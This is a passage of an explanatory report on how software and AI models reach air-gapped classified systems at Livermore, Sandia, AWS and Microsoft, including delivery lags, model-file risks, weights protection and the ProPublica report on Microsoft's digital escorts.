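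The researcher starts the installation as soon as the files arrive, but a dependency is missing. She requests it the same day. Reviewers approve it in three days, but it has to wait for the next weekly transfer, which delays her seven days in total. The installation then stops at another missing dependency, which adds another seven. She has now waited 20.5 days, and she would have avoided 14 of them by resolving every dependency on the low side first.

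More generally, suppose transfers run every *c* days, review takes *r* days (at most *c*), and *n* missing dependencies turn up one after another. The average wait is then *r* + *c*/2 + *nc*. The table compares the example with two variations.

| Transfer schedule | Review time | Wait with a complete list | Wait with two missing dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 3 days | 6.5 days | 20.5 days |
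| Weekly | 1 day | 4.5 days | 18.5 days |
| Continuous | 3 days | 3 days | 9 days |

Cutting the review from three days to one saves far less time than a complete list would. If the researcher discovers both missing packages at the same time, they can request them together and lose only one week.

Livermore has a nearly continuous link and reviews accounts instead of incoming files, so none of these rows describes it. The laboratory publishes how long a file takes to cross, but apparently not how long researchers wait for a working program.

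### Python and machine learning packages

This method works less well for Python, the main language of machine learning. Python's standard installer, pip, usually downloads packages as ready-made files called wheels. A wheel that contains compiled code works only with certain Python versions and types of machine. A wheel for PyTorch, a neural network library that many researchers use, must also match the GPU software. Someone who collects the wrong wheel on the low side may discover the mistake only after the transfer.

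For El Capitan and related machines, Livermore used to recommend PyTorch 2.8 wheels that its staff had built and stored in a laboratory repository. Its newer guide recommends public wheels from PyTorch's own site instead. This saves staff the work of building wheels, but the laboratory has to trust files that outsiders compiled. The install command in the guide contains a web address that El Capitan cannot reach from the classified side, so users there presumably install from a local copy.

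Delays matter because old versions can have bugs as well as lack features. The earlier guide told users of AMD GPUs, the type in El Capitan, to install PyTorch 2.7 or later because older versions had known bugs.

Livermore reduces the number of separate imports with WEAVE, a set of ready-made Python environments that it provides on all its computing centre's machines. The environments include PyTorch, and users share a read-only copy. Researchers who can use the standard version do not have to transfer anything. Those who need an unusual library can build on the WEAVE environment but still have to bring in the extra packages.

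Ferrell and colleagues had a different problem with Python, because their team supplied one set of packages and the scientists who wrote a simulation code supplied another. When a user loaded both, packages could disappear or conflict. Spack also allows only one copy of some packages that extend Python in each environment, so the team had to rewrite recipes whenever it needed several.

### Sandia's work to stay aligned with Livermore

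The three weapons laboratories also have to keep their software consistent across sites. Scientists at Livermore used a simulation code called Hydra to design the December 2022 experiment that first achieved fusion ignition, and analysts at Sandia wanted to run it on their own computers. *Supporting Hydra at SNL* (Lawson, Beckwith and Heer, 2022) describes how a Sandia team assembled the software that Hydra depends on.

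The team did not have Hydra's source code, so it tested two representative libraries, Hypre and MFEM. Sandia's administrators supported OpenMPI, software that lets the nodes of a supercomputer communicate, on all their machines. OpenMPI had caused bugs for the Hydra developers, so the Sandia team built and maintained an alternative that the administrators did not fully support.

Staff kept the two sites aligned by hand. They copied Spack recipes from a Livermore code repository to one at Sandia, which required two-factor authentication, and coordinated software changes by email. Spack lacked some Python modules, so the team managed those with Miniconda, a separate package manager. Lawson and colleagues did not report how many hours this work took.

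The Livermore repository was in the unclassified Restricted Zone, so this work did not involve a transfer across an air gap. The extra work came from the two sites having separate logins and different software. A classified transfer adds approvals and delays to these problems.

The laboratories set up the Tri-Lab Remote Computing Enablement programme to make their computing centres work more like one. In 2022 it had four parts:

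- shared trust between the sites' login systems, so that users have to log in fewer times
- automatic building and testing of code on another laboratory's machines
- faster networks between the sites
- better systems for moving data, with similar procedures at each laboratory

Automated jobs would run under the account of the user who started them. A job at another site would therefore have no more access than that user, which would limit the damage if someone slipped hostile code into it.

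The laboratories have also centralised some of their classified computing. LLNL (2026) reported the launch of the Enterprise Secure Network Hub, a shared classified environment meant to speed up weapon design across the nuclear complex, with Livermore as its primary data centre. Sharing one environment should leave fewer copies of software to update, though a fault or intrusion there could affect more sites.

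### Language models on Livermore's classified network

Livermore runs its own language model service, LLamaMe, on all three zones. Researchers can chat with a model or call it from their own programs. The service opened on the unclassified zones in September 2024 and was due on the classified zone in April 2025 (LLNL, 2025), a date Venezuela (2025) later confirmed in *LLamaMe (LLM) API and RAGged LLaMa*. The laboratory has not explained the gap of about seven months.

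Isolation seems to have delayed the service most when staff first set it up, and later updates probably took less time. LLNL announced an upgrade to Meta's Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, for the Collaboration Zone and the classified zone in the same bulletin. The classified version accepted inputs of up to 110,000 tokens, compared with 64,000, and ran on newer GPUs. LLNL announced the next expansion in bulletin 596 for the unclassified zones and bulletin 598 for the classified one, which suggests a short gap.

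According to LLNL, the classified service offered six models after that expansion, including Meta's Llama 4 Scout and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. All six are open-weight, and the newest, gpt-oss, was released in August 2025. LLNL named Nvidia H100 and AMD MI250 GPUs for the service, so at least some of these models run on hardware other than El Capitan's.

LLNL gives each user $500 a year to spend on commercial models for unclassified work and bars classified data. *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (Westlund 2026) described the same arrangement in April 2026. Livermore scientists can use one commercial model, o3, for classified questions, on Venado at Los Alamos.

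Westlund also offered hardware and ready-made software to researchers who wanted to train or fine-tune models on the laboratory's own data, but he did not name any model trained on classified data. A limited number of projects could use a system that lets a language model search their documents.

Researchers can also bring in their own models, but LLNL tells them to treat the download like a software installation because a model file can contain hostile code. Its guide rates safetensors files as low risk and PyTorch's older .pt files as high risk, because the .pt files use a Python format that can run commands when someone opens them. Users must also record the model's exact version, source and developer. The Department of Energy bans models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on its equipment, including versions with open weights.

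Anyone who runs their own model is responsible for checking that it is still approved. The laboratory can withdraw approval after a model is on the classified network.

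## Amazon's Secret and Top Secret cloud regions

The weapons laboratories run isolated computers for their own scientists. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents isolated computing to many agencies from data centres that it owns and staffs. It groups its data centres into regions, each with its own copy of the company's services. Four regions are for classified work, two at Secret and two at Top Secret.

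Most public information about these regions comes from Amazon, which sells access to them. Government assessments are rarely public, so the main outside evidence is statements from a few customers.

### From one intelligence contract to four regions

Amazon opened its first government region, GovCloud, for unclassified work in 2011. It later won a contract of about $600 million to provide cloud computing to the CIA and other intelligence agencies. Its first Top Secret region opened in northern Virginia in 2014, according to Defense One's *Amazon Offers 2nd Air-Gapped Cloud For Top-Secret Data*.

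The first Secret region followed in 2017. Silicon UK's *AWS 'Secret Region' Serves US Government Customers* (2017) reported that intelligence agencies could use it at once under their existing contract. Other departments needed their own contracts, and Amazon did not say when it would have the accreditation to serve them. John Edwards, then the CIA's chief information officer, had called the Amazon deal the "best decision we ever made". He said the move to the cloud had improved security and lowered maintenance costs. Edwards knew the service as a customer, but he may have been biased because his agency had chosen Amazon.

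Top Secret-West opened in 2021 at an undisclosed location more than 1,000 miles from the first Top Secret region. An agency can keep copies of its data in both regions in case one fails. In 2020 the CIA had chosen Amazon and four competitors, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM, for contracts that could be worth tens of billions of dollars over 15 years. When Top Secret-West opened, Defense One reported that Microsoft was Amazon's only rival accredited for Top Secret data.

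Amazon announced a second Secret region, Secret-West, in June 2025 and opened it on 22 October, according to a launch notice from AWS (2025). AWS's *Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025* quoted Leo Garciga, the US Army's chief information officer, welcoming the region as a "highly resilient backup site". The region had not yet opened, so he was describing what the Army expected of it.

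Amazon still offers all four regions. On 30 June 2026 it launched Secret Cloud for Industry, which lets defence contractors run their own classified work in the older Secret region, now called Secret-East. Before then, contractors generally had to build and maintain their own classified systems, according to Intelligence Community News' *AWS launches Secret Cloud for Industry*. An executive told Washington Technology that Amazon designed the service to cut the time needed to set up a classified environment from months to days (*AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*, 2026). No contractor appears to have published a figure that would test this. According to MeriTalk, Amazon said the service holds a provisional authorisation at Impact Level 6, the level for Secret data.

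Amazon is also adding computing power for AI. In November 2025 it announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity for government customers, with construction to begin in 2026. Amazon said the plan covered its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions. Soon afterwards, David Schatzman of AWS and a colleague gave a slightly different account in a talk, which Kazuya published as a machine transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. They said Amazon would spread the money over ten years, put the equipment in existing regions and include the ordinary commercial cloud. Amazon has not said how it will divide the capacity among these regions, so outsiders cannot tell how much will be on classified networks.

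### A separate copy of every service

Amazon's ordinary cloud depends on engineers who can change it remotely at any time. In a submission to NIST, AWS described its software as one part of a continuous cycle in which engineers learn from daily operations and send out updates. An air gap interrupts this cycle because engineers cannot send an update straight into the isolated region or watch what it does there.

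The highest-level division in Amazon's cloud is a partition, a set of regions with its own identity system. An account in one partition does not exist in another. Amazon engineers Don McGarry and Michelle Thissen explained this in a 2025 talk, and Kazuya published a machine transcript of it in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Their examples were the commercial, GovCloud and Chinese partitions, but Amazon's job ads use the same term for the classified regions. A classified region therefore cannot rely on the public cloud for its login system or anything else it needs to run.

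Amazon has to copy a great deal of software into these regions. EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, consists of a couple of hundred smaller services, each with a team of eight to ten engineers. AWS has hundreds of public services and probably thousands of internal ones. Many have circular dependencies. For example, EC2 stores data in S3, Amazon's file storage service, and S3 runs on EC2.

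Livermore's staff use Spack to identify all of a program's dependencies before they move it. McGarry considered this impractical for EC2, because each team changes its code every day and a complete list would be out of date the next day. Amazon's engineers instead start services in groups of 20 to 50. Until its dependencies are available, a service either keeps trying to start or starts and returns errors. In one example McGarry gave, about three quarters of the services might start without help, and engineers would repair the rest. The same design lets a region recover from a power failure without hundreds of engineers logging in, which would be especially useful in regions where few engineers are allowed to log in.

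To build its São Paulo region in 2010, Amazon had a specialist fly from Seattle with three portable drives, one for each group of data centres in the region. He installed the first software by hand and, as McGarry told it, made more mistakes as he went along. Amazon now starts a new region inside an existing one:

1. Engineers set up a temporary environment in the existing region and make it look like the new one to the software inside.
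2. They build the basic services there, which borrow the existing region's storage until the new region has its own.
3. When the new hardware is ready, they move the services and data onto it.
4. They block traffic between the two regions, wait to see whether anything still tries to cross, and then disconnect them.

The new region can then run alone. But McGarry and Thissen were describing ordinary regions, and the method needs a two-way connection during construction. For a classified region, Amazon could use the method before any secrets arrive or start from another region at the same classification level, but it has not explained which it does. Amazon could not have started the first Top Secret region from an earlier classified one, because it had none.

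McGarry said that adding a group of data centres to an existing region takes longer than building a new region, because engineers have to protect the customers already there and limit how much they change in a day. This could slow the government AI investment if Amazon has to expand existing regions in this way.

### How new code gets in

Amazon builds, tests and deploys new code through automated pipelines. AWS's job advertisement *ADC Engineer II, ADC Route53* says that engineers in its classified regions must keep these pipelines "within parity with commercial regions". This implies that builds arrive from the commercial side and that staff deploy them through separate pipelines inside the classified regions. Amazon has not described how it moves its own builds into those regions.

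AWS Diode is a cross-domain solution that runs inside Amazon's cloud. A customer puts data in S3, and Diode delivers it to the other security domain. In December 2020, its only purpose was to support the US government by controlling data flowing into the classified regions, according to AWS's *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020). Commercial companies could use it only to supply the government with data or services.

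Customers can use another company's transfer system, but AWS does not allow them to put their own hardware in its data centres. AWS's *Sample Architectures* argued for using Diode instead, partly because running such a system takes a lot of staff time. The argument is plausible, although Amazon benefits if customers accept it.

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which authorises clouds for the Defense Department, also uses Amazon's. Its software developers often had to burn CDs by hand to move files from unclassified to classified systems. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) announced in June 2025 that they could instead use Amazon's cross-domain solution to transfer files between Impact Level 5 systems, which hold sensitive unclassified data, and Impact Level 6 systems, which hold classified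 data.

Mohseni called the new process faster but gave no transfer times, and he was promoting the agency's own development service. But his account supports Amazon's claim that the government has approved the technology for real use. It also suggests that approval can be slow, because Amazon had a cross-domain service by 2020 and DISA's developers still relied on discs years later.

Amazon advertises "complete physical and network isolation" for the Top Secret cloud. AWS also offers dedicated connections between that cloud and customers' own networks, so the region is isolated from the internet but not from all other networks. A region with an automatic transfer service also doesn't meet the strict definition of an air gap. The isolation may still be very strong, since a one-way link gives an outside attacker no direct way to retrieve data. Its strength depends on the approved equipment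 and the people who run it, and outsiders cannot inspect either.

### Cleared operators inside, authors outside

Amazon's classified regions have their own workforce, called Amazon Dedicated Cloud (ADC). Its separate data centre and network staff design and run facilities on isolated networks at several classification levels, according to Amazon's *Data Center Infrastructure and Network Operations*. Other teams look after particular services. Engineers on the AI team do everything from ordering hardware to deploying software, according to Amazon's *ADC Engineer II, AI/ML ADC*.

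Candidates for these engineering jobs need an active TS/SCI clearance, must have passed a polygraph, and must accept an equivalent clearance from each agency they work for. The technical requirements are more modest. According to Amazon's *AWS Dedicated Cloud Engineer, Region Reliability Engineering*, one reliability team accepts an associate's degree or a professional certificate, with a year's experience of Unix-type systems and networking. The people who can enter the region are mainly operators, and most of the services' developers work outside it.

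Amazon created that reliability team in April 2024 to standardise work such as replacing login credentials, maintaining machines and deploying software. It wanted engineers to find and eliminate "frequent manual tasks". Amazon had been running isolated regions for about ten years by then, and staff were evidently still doing some of the work by hand. In another ad for the reliability staff, AWS sought people to automate repetitive tasks using tools that included AI models.

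Suppose an update makes a database service in the Top Secret region reject some requests. An alarm goes to the cleared engineer on call, who has to work from a secure facility. The engineer can read the logs, restart machines, roll back the update or follow written instructions for known faults.

If the update itself has a bug, the cleared engineer has to tell the team that wrote it. Amazon lists "providing insight into the air-gapped operations to service owning teams" as one of the job's duties but has not published the procedure. Under the general rules for classified systems, the engineer would either describe the fault in unclassified terms or have someone review a log extract before it leaves the region. The team then tries to reproduce the fault in a commercial region and sends a fix in the next build.

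A fault that depends on classified data, or on differences between the isolated region and the public one, would be much harder to reproduce. If the developers guess the cause wrong, they find out only after the corrected build has crossed into the isolated region and failed there.

Separating authors from operators also weakens the authors' incentive to be careful. At Amazon, the team that writes a service normally answers its alarms, so an engineer who makes a careless change may have to get up at night to fix it. McGarry said that when a central team took over building regions, the authors had less reason to keep their own automation working. Clearance rules force the same split in the classified regions, where someone other than the author has to respond to a bad change. An AI lab that gave only a small operations team access to its weights would probably have the same problem.

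### How long services take to arrive

The table compares the month each service or model became generally available in Amazon's commercial cloud with the month it arrived in a classified region. Lags are rounded to the nearest month. A dash means the date is unknown, though the service may be available.

| Service or model | Commercial launch | Arrival in Top Secret | Arrival in Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
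| AWS Organizations, which controls many accounts centrally | February 2017 | — | December 2024 (94 months) |
| AWS Network Firewall | November 2020 | — | August 2025 (57 months) |
| Amazon Bedrock, which hosts AI models | September 2023 | January 2025 (16 months) | November 2025 (26 months) |
| Titan Text Embeddings V2, an Amazon model used for search | April 2024 | January 2025 (8 months) | November 2025 (19 months) |
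| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded version | October 2024 | January 2025 (3 months) | — |
| Amazon Nova Lite, a small general model | December 2024 | — | November 2025 (12 months) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | — | November 2025 (2 months, as a government version) |

The two longest waits were for Organizations (AWS 2024) and Network Firewall (AWS 2025), according to AWS launch notices. The air gap alone cannot explain a wait of nearly eight years, since Amazon added other services to these regions during that time. Customers may not have asked for these two, or Amazon may have assigned its limited cleared staff to other work. Commercial regions also receive new services at different times, so part of the lag would exist even without isolation.

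Bedrock reached the Top Secret region in January 2025 (AWS News Feed, *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AWS Top Secret*, 2025) and the Secret region ten months later, so classification level does not explain the order either. When Amazon opened the Secret region in 2017, it said customers could use the same tools there as in the Top Secret region. It has not said why Bedrock arrived at different times. Possible reasons include demand from intelligence agencies and the supply of suitable AI chips.

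The Claude models arrived two and three months after their public release, a much shorter wait than Bedrock's and also shorter than the 134 days between o3's public release and Los Alamos's announcement. However, each Claude model arrived on the day Bedrock opened in the region, when Amazon would have wanted a recent model to offer. The dates do not show how quickly Amazon replaced those models afterwards.

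The table probably understates the typical lag because it omits services that never reached a classified region.

Services can also arrive with features missing. Bedrock opened in the Top Secret cloud with a console, a test area and Guardrails, which filters a model's inputs and outputs. It lacked Knowledge Bases, which connects a model to a customer's documents, and Agents, which lets a model carry out tasks using other software. Both had been available commercially since November 2023. In its launch announcement, AWS promoted searching classified documents as a major use of Bedrock, but customers who wanted this had to build the connection themselves or wait for Knowledge Bases.

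Two regions at the same classification level may also differ in what they offer. Amazon's launch notice for Bedrock at Secret named only Secret-East, and Amazon (2026) named the same region for Secret Cloud for Industry. Defence customers also have to check AWS's separate list of Secret cloud services authorised at Impact Level 6.

### Third-party software

Government customers can also get some of the non-Amazon software they want from the AWS Marketplace for the US Intelligence Community, an online catalogue that Amazon opened in 2016. When Amazon extended it to the Secret region, customers there could choose from 170 products by 30 vendors, according to Tucci's *AWS Marketplace now available in the AWS Secret Region*. The commercial AWS Marketplace has thousands.

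Tucci, who leads the programme at Amazon, described two checks. Amazon scans and tests each product to make sure it works in the Secret region before listing it. For classified work, the government also checks whether foreign owners could control or influence the vendor. Neither check guarantees that a later update is safe, and Tucci did not describe how Amazon tests updates or how quickly they reach customers.

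A product in the catalogue might need the internet to check for updates or verify its licence, which won't work in an isolated region. Testing the product there before listing it should expose such problems, which a vendor might never notice in the commercial cloud.

Vendors have to repeat work for each classification level. Defence and intelligence customers have to test and deploy a program separately on each network, as Kion pointed out in *Get Cloud Visibility and Control in Secret Regions*. Kion sells software for managing cloud accounts, and offered it in Amazon's classified regions before AWS Organizations became available in the Secret region. Outside vendors can therefore fill some of the gaps that exist because Amazon's own services arrive late, provided their products get through the same barriers.

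Many software companies cannot meet the requirements for staff, buildings and authorisation on their own. Some pay an intermediary. Second Front runs Game Warden, a platform that former military and civilian specialists created to take a vendor's program from the unclassified side to the classified one. Sims, Minichino and Diepenbrock, in *How Second Front Game Warden enables classified workloads on AWS*, described how it works:

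1. The vendor needs a contract with a federal agency, and supplies its program on the unclassified side.
2. Game Warden scans the program for known vulnerabilities and checks its configuration against Defense Department security guides.
3. If the program passes, Second Front moves it to the classification level that the customer needs. The program can rely on security measures that Game Warden already has in place, which reduces what the vendor must document.
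4. Game Warden keeps monitoring the program and can block an update, or restore the earlier version, if a weakness exceeds the limit set by the agency.

Sims works for Second Front, and the other two authors work for Amazon. They gave no figures for how long an update takes or how many updates the platform blocks. Amazon's own compliance programme for partner companies has a similar aim, and AWS is extending it to the Secret and Top Secret clouds.

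An intermediary such as Game Warden saves each vendor from building its own route into a classified region. But many programs then share the same route, so an attacker who took control of Game Warden's pipeline might be able to tamper with several of them at once. Scans for known weaknesses would probably miss malicious code written for such an attack.

### Outside AI models

Amazon's launch announcements name only one outside AI developer, Anthropic. Bedrock opened in the Top Secret cloud with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the Secret cloud it opened with Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5, one of the models Anthropic makes for national security customers, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025). The other models at both launches were Amazon's own.

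Amazon planned to add more models to the Top Secret cloud during 2025, but it is unclear which ones it offers there now. It is also uncertain whether agencies still use Claude, because President Trump ordered them to stop using Anthropic's technology. Amazon, OpenAI and Google signed agreements with the Defense Department in 2026 for AI on classified networks, but they do not show that OpenAI's or Google's models run in Amazon's regions.

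Bedrock customers send prompts to Amazon's service and receive answers without ever handling a model's weights. At Los Alamos, OpenAI instead put its weights on a computer that the customer owns. With Bedrock, Anthropic has to trust Amazon with a copy of its weights, but not every agency that uses them. RAND called for something close to this, with ways to answer queries without releasing the weights, but it wanted sealed hardware to enforce the restriction. Amazon relies at least partly on its staff and software.

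AWS says customers use the same programming interface for every model, so they can switch to a new version with few code changes. Amazon still has to bring the new weights into the region, install them on suitable chips and obtain any approval the change needs. Customers then have to test the new version, because it may answer the same prompt differently. If Amazon keeps the old version available in the meantime, it needs enough chips to run both. Amazon has not published a schedule for replacing models in the classified regions or the steps it follows.

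AWS states that Bedrock does not retain customers' prompts, use them to improve its models or share them with model providers. The region's isolation supports the last claim, because Anthropic cannot connect to the region over the internet to collect prompts. Anthropic also cannot monitor for misuse there as it can on its own service. OpenAI accepted the same limitation at Los Alamos.

Isolation does not protect data from Amazon, whose staff run the region. Amazon encrypts data in storage and in transit, and customers can add their own encryption keys for stored data. But a model has to work on readable text, so customers depend on Amazon's controls to keep its operators from reading prompts during processing. Anthropic depends on the same controls to protect its weights. The government officials who authorised the regions may have tested these controls, but no customer or auditor appears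 to have published the results.

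## Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret regions and the isolated GPT-4

Microsoft runs closed copies of its cloud, Azure, for Secret and Top Secret work. It entered this business years after Amazon, but in May 2024 it claimed to be the first company to run a major language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, entirely cut off from the internet. Enough dates are public to distinguish the time spent on engineering from the time spent waiting for government approval.

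In 2025 journalists revealed that engineers in China had helped maintain Microsoft's cloud systems for the Defense Department. The systems the journalists identified were unclassified, but the same staffing problem could arise on any restricted system.

### Two classified clouds

Microsoft unveiled Azure Government Secret in October 2017. In April 2019 it opened two regions, more than 500 miles apart, to trial customers before the regions were accredited. Approval for Secret data at Impact Level 6 came later, apparently in early 2020. By then the cloud had more than 35 services, and Microsoft was adding a third region.

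Microsoft announced Azure Government Top Secret in December 2020, while it was being accredited (Route Fifty, *Microsoft introduces Top Secret cloud*, 2020). It became generally available on 16 August 2021 (Route Fifty, *Microsoft unwraps top secret cloud*, 2021), seven years after Amazon's first Top Secret region. According to Microsoft, it opened with more than 60 services, an authorisation to operate under ICD 503 and buildings accredited under ICD 705.

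The number of services in a region can differ from the number approved for a particular use. Microsoft counted 73 services in the Secret cloud in August 2021. Ten months later, its *Azure Government Secret expands DoD IL6 services, receives highest level information categorization* (2022) gave the number covered by its Impact Level 6 authorisation as "more than 60". New products can also go on sale elsewhere long before they have classified approval. MeriTalk's *Microsoft Launches Azure Enclave for Sensitive Government Cloud Workloads* described a product that Microsoft launched in its commercial and unclassified government clouds in October 2026, while it was still seeking approval for Secret and intelligence work.

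Under the Impact Level 6 rules, a Secret cloud may connect only to SIPRNet, the Defense Department's Secret network, and its hardware must be physically separate from hardware used by non-federal customers. Federal agencies can share machines, with software keeping their data apart. Cleared US citizens operate the Secret cloud, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Azure Government Top Secret* (2021) reported that the government clouds have their own data centres, optical fibre and American staff. Microsoft calls its Secret and Top Secret clouds air-gapped, although they connect to classified government networks, as Amazon's do.

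Microsoft encourages customers to "build low and deploy high", which means developing a program in an unclassified cloud and then installing it in a classified one. If the classified cloud lacks a service that the program uses, the customer has to rewrite part of the program or wait for the service to become available. Microsoft does not appear to have published how its own updates reach the classified regions, or how many cleared people it employs there.

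In March 2026 Microsoft added confidential virtual machines at every classification level, according to its *Azure Government* blog. The processors running these machines keep a program's memory encrypted while it runs, which makes that memory harder for the cloud's staff to read. Customers could then need to trust the operator less. But large language models run mostly on GPUs, so the feature may not protect prompts that customers send to a model.

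Customers can also run Azure software on their own hardware, with no connection to Microsoft's cloud. In February 2026 Microsoft extended this option to large AI models, as Help Net Security reported in *Microsoft expands Sovereign Cloud security with governance, local productivity and AI* (2026). For email and documents, these customers get Exchange Server and SharePoint Server, which Microsoft promises to support until at least 2035.

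### Building the isolated GPT-4

At first, OpenAI's models ran only in Microsoft's commercial cloud. Microsoft built a secure route to them for customers of its unclassified government cloud, but intelligence agencies could not use this route for classified work because each prompt would have left the classified network.

The isolated version took 18 months, according to Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*. She interviewed William Chappell, Microsoft's chief technology officer for strategic missions, who led the project. It went roughly as follows:

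1. Chappell's team began in 2022, unsure how to go about it.
2. Microsoft overhauled an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa.
3. It installed GPT-4 and the software that supports it in an isolated cloud, on a network that only the US government can reach.
4. The service went live on Thursday 2 May 2024 and could answer questions and write code.
5. Microsoft announced it on 7 May, with testing and accreditation by the intelligence agencies still to come.

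Manson did not explain what the overhaul in Iowa involved, or whether that machine now runs the isolated model.

The team started work on the isolated system around November 2022, eighteen months before May 2024 and four months before OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public.

The claim to be first depends on what counts as a major model. Anyone could already download a smaller open-weight model and run it on a disconnected computer. Microsoft ran one of the most capable commercial models of the time in isolation, as a service that many people could share.

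Chappell told Manson that about 10,000 people would in theory have access. Officials still had to approve the service before staff could use it on classified systems, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Microsoft deploys air-gapped AI for classified defense, intelligence customers* (2024). In DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024), Chappell would not predict when that would happen, explaining that "the government has a say."

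OpenAI banned military use of its models until January 2024, so Microsoft was preparing the isolated system during much of the ban. Mint's *Pentagon quietly began testing OpenAI models in 2023 despite military ban* relayed a WIRED report that the Pentagon had already experimented with OpenAI's models through Microsoft. A Microsoft spokesman told WIRED that the service came under Microsoft's terms. A frontier lab that gives a cloud company its weights may therefore have less control over who uses the model than its published rules suggest.

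### Why Microsoft called the model static

Chappell described the isolated GPT-4 as static, meaning it could read files but would not learn from them or from the internet. Putting a document in a prompt does not change the model's weights, so the model cannot use the document in a later conversation unless someone supplies it again.

Intelligence agencies had a particular reason to want fixed weights. If an analyst pasted in a report that identified a secret source, and Microsoft later trained the shared model on that conversation, an analyst on another project might ask a related question and receive the source's name. Even if both analysts held Top Secret clearances, the second would have no right to that information. Keeping the weights fixed prevents such leaks through training. Chappell said it would keep the government's model "clean".

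The public version of GPT-4 did not change its weights during a conversation either. Unlike with the isolated version, though, a company can save the conversations afterwards and use them to train a later model.

A static model also goes out of date. GPT-4 could not know about events after its training unless users supplied the relevant documents.

Reports conflicted over whether customers could train the isolated model further. Nextgov/FCW reported that they could not, because the model was air-gapped. But Chappell told DefenseScoop that "they can fine tune it, they can add their own data". An air gap alone does not prevent training, because an organisation can train a model on an isolated network if the weights, data and chips are there. The most likely explanation is that the shared model stays fixed but an agency can fine-tune a separate copy.

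The terms Microsoft published in January 2025 are consistent with this. In *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025), Microsoft promised that it would not use customers' prompts to fine-tune its models, unless a customer chose to fine-tune one with its own data, and that OpenAI would not receive the prompts. The same announcement covered Azure Machine Learning, which agencies can use to train open-source models or build their own. A Top Secret customer can therefore now create weights that contain secrets, and has to restrict who can query the resulting model.

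### How the lag changed

The isolated service went live 415 days, or about 13.5 months, after OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Users then had to wait for approval. Microsoft announced on 16 January 2025 that officials had authorised its Azure OpenAI Service for Top Secret work under ICD 503. The announcement came 259 days after the service went live and 674 days, or 22 months, after GPT-4's public release.

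By then Microsoft was offering the newer GPT-4o. The table gives the lag for each OpenAI model that Microsoft named in its announcements about the classified regions.

| Model | Public release | Milestone in the classified regions | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Live in Top Secret but not accredited, 2 May 2024 | 415 days |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Authorisation for Top Secret announced, 16 January 2025 | 248 days |
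| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Available in Secret and Top Secret, 15 January 2026 | 35 days |

The lag fell sharply, even though only the first of the three figures excludes accreditation time. GPT-5.2 also arrived much faster than o3 did at Los Alamos.

Officials had already authorised the service that delivers the models, so the release may have been faster because they needed to review only what was new. The newer Nvidia H200 GPUs that Microsoft announced for both classified clouds in December 2025 may also have helped. Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (2026) attributes the "accelerated release timeline" partly to customers' requests, but gives no breakdown of the 35 days.

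Some of these lags may be overstated because they are measured using announcement dates. DISA, the agency that approves clouds for the Defense Department, authorised Azure OpenAI for the Secret cloud in early February 2025, but Microsoft did not announce this until 16 April (Phillips, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*). As at Amazon, Microsoft's Secret cloud got its AI service after the Top Secret cloud did.

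A model that arrives *L* days after its public release and is replaced *R* days later is *L* + *R* days old by then, so a short lag on arrival does not keep it current. GPT-5.2 was 35 days old when it reached the classified clouds. By 9 September 2026 it was 272 days old, and Microsoft's government blog had announced no newer model for Secret or Top Secret. Microsoft brought three GPT-5.6 models to its government cloud that day, but Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) did not mention either classified cloud.

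Commercial customers could use GPT-6.2 from 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft (2026). If the classified clouds still had GPT-5.2 on that date, their model was 341 days old. Microsoft may have installed a newer model without announcing it. If it did not, the 35-day lag was a single fast delivery, and classified users then fell behind again.

### Engineers in China and their American escorts

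In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems for nearly a decade. The department required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft had a global workforce, so it paired foreign engineers with cleared Americans called "digital escorts".

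When an engineer in China took on a repair, an escort in the United States joined a video call and copied the engineer's commands into the government system. DISA said the foreign experts had no direct access and only advised the people who carried out the work. But an escort told ProPublica that the escorts pasted in the commands with little inspection.

All the Defense Department systems that ProPublica identified were at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations. DISA also said the department used escorts "in select unclassified environments". The job advertisements may cause confusion because they asked for a Secret clearance, even though the systems held no Secret data.

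Microsoft's classified regions have stricter rules on staff and connections. A Secret cloud connects only to SIPRNet, so an escort could not have shared a session there with someone in China over an ordinary video call. The public evidence about who works in these regions comes mainly from Microsoft, but ProPublica's reporting doesn't contradict it.

Foreign engineers could still affect a classified region without logging in to it. Microsoft built the Secret cloud on the same architecture as commercial Azure, and code written anywhere in the company might eventually run there. Checking the nationality of a region's operators therefore does little to establish who wrote its software. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who presented the company's case to officials, defended the use of foreign staff by arguing that the government already accepted this risk. He recalled asking an official whether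 only US citizens had written the code in another supplier's product, and the official could not be sure.

### What escorts earned and what they could judge

The staffing company Insight Global advertised for an escort in January 2025 at a starting rate of $18 an hour. The main requirement was a Secret clearance, and technical skills were preferred but not required. One escort told ProPublica that the company had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of requests a month from Microsoft's staff in China. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," the escort said.

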